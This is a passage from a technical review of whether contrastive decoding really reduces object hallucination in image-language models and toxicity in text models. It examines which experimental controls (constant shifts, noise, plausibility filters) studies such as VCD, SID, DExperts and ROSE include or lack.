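POPE, a common benchmark, tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture. Chen and colleagues report in *CONCOR* that the SID method raised accuracy from 83.1 to 84.7 per cent, but also raised the share of absent objects that the model claimed to see from 8.1 to 8.9 per cent. SID had made the model more likely to answer "yes", which improved its accuracy because it had been missing many objects that were present. Another method, AvisC, had slightly lower accuracy than SID, at 84.5 per cent,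 but with it the model found more of the objects that were present and claimed to see fewer absent ones than it did without steering.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They replaced the subtraction with a constant that contains no information about any image and shifts the balance between "yes" and "no" equally for every question. At its best value, the constant gave 86.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.5 per cent for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested.

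Image captions have no "yes" or "no" to shift, so Bendre and colleagues tested the plausibility filter instead, applying it to ordinary sampling without subtraction. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object missing from the picture. VCD subtracts the predictions for a noisy image, and SID subtracts the predictions from a run that keeps only the least informative parts of the image.

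| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD with filter | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID with filter | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Filter alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best in all three models. The filter alone beat both contrastive methods in two of them. The filter makes sampling more like greedy decoding by removing unlikely words, and this seems to account for most of the gain over ordinary sampling.

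Another control replaced the subtracted difference with random noise of about the same size. With noise, 51.4 per cent of LLaVA's captions contained invented objects, compared with 57.2 per cent with VCD. Noise carries no information about which objects are real, so adding it presumably gained nothing over the filter alone. The two-point difference between the noise control and the filter alone is about what chance would produce with 500 images.

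Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Logits* that the filter mainly corrects a problem caused by the subtraction, which penalises common words such as "the" and "of" because the negative distribution also makes them likely. This is true of ROSE's formula, which divides by the negative probability without giving extra weight to the original distribution. The argument is less convincing for the formula used in *Beyond Logits*, which does give the original extra weight and so offsets the penalty whenever the two distributions agree.

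Bendre and colleagues conclude that contrastive decoding doesn't reduce invented objects at all, but this may be too broad. *CONCOR* compares the scores of real and invented objects at the same point in the same text, before any filtering, and found that some methods consistently favoured the real ones. Toxicity may also be an easier target, because an anti-expert can learn to recognise insults, usually from the words, whereas whether a cat is in the picture depends on the image.

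### Which controls do the toxicity studies lack?

| Control | Self-debiasing | DExperts | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decoding rule with and without steering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subtracting something other than a bad persona | No | No | Yes |
| Constant shift towards one answer | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Random noise of the same size | No | No | No |
| Direct check of which words lose probability | No | No | No |

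The main objection from the image studies doesn't apply to the first row, because the decoding rule stays the same and so a filter can't explain the gain. ROSE's empty and random-word prompts are the closest thing to a noise control, and they produced much of its gain on CValues.

Even so, subtraction can itself make sampling more like greedy decoding, which makes continuations more alike. This can greatly lower the usual toxicity statistics, because they record the worst of 25 continuations. If each continuation has a 3 per cent chance of being toxic, 25 independent ones have a 53 per cent chance of including a toxic one, while 25 identical ones have only a 3 per cent chance. Lowering the temperature could therefore produce an impressive result without any persona, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

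The full version of DExperts produced continuations almost as varied as GPT-2's, so repetition can't explain its lower toxicity. The anti-expert-only version produced less varied continuations, which may account for some of its lower toxicity.

The missing constant matters most for ROSE's multiple-choice results. On SafetyBench's Chinese questions, Alpaca-13B gained 1.2 points overall. Its accuracy rose from 52.5 to 63.2 per cent on unfairness and bias but fell in five of the other six categories, including from 64.9 to 61.7 per cent on offensiveness. Random guessing gets about half the questions right in these two categories, so most of them probably offer only two answers. A general shift towards one answer could therefore raise accuracy in one category and lower it in the other. On the English questions, Vicuna-13B's accuracy rose by 7.3 points on offensiveness and fell by 4.2 on unfairness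 and bias. Zhong and colleagues report only accuracy, not how often each model chose each answer, which would show whether such a shift occurred.

The CValues results raise the same suspicion. ROSE increased the accuracy of LLaMA2-7B, which had no instruction tuning, from 56.5 to 63.0 per cent. That removed about 15 per cent of its errors, the same share as in the chat version. If the gain depended on playing the persona described in the reverse prompt, the model without instruction tuning should have benefited less than the chat version.

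*CONCOR*'s direct test would be easy to adapt to toxicity. Researchers could choose openings with two likely next words, one that people judge abusive in context and one harmless, and record whether subtraction favours the harmless one. If the harmless words included identity terms and African American English, the test would also measure the damage subtraction does to them. It wouldn't need a toxicity classifier, so it would still work after Perspective API closes.
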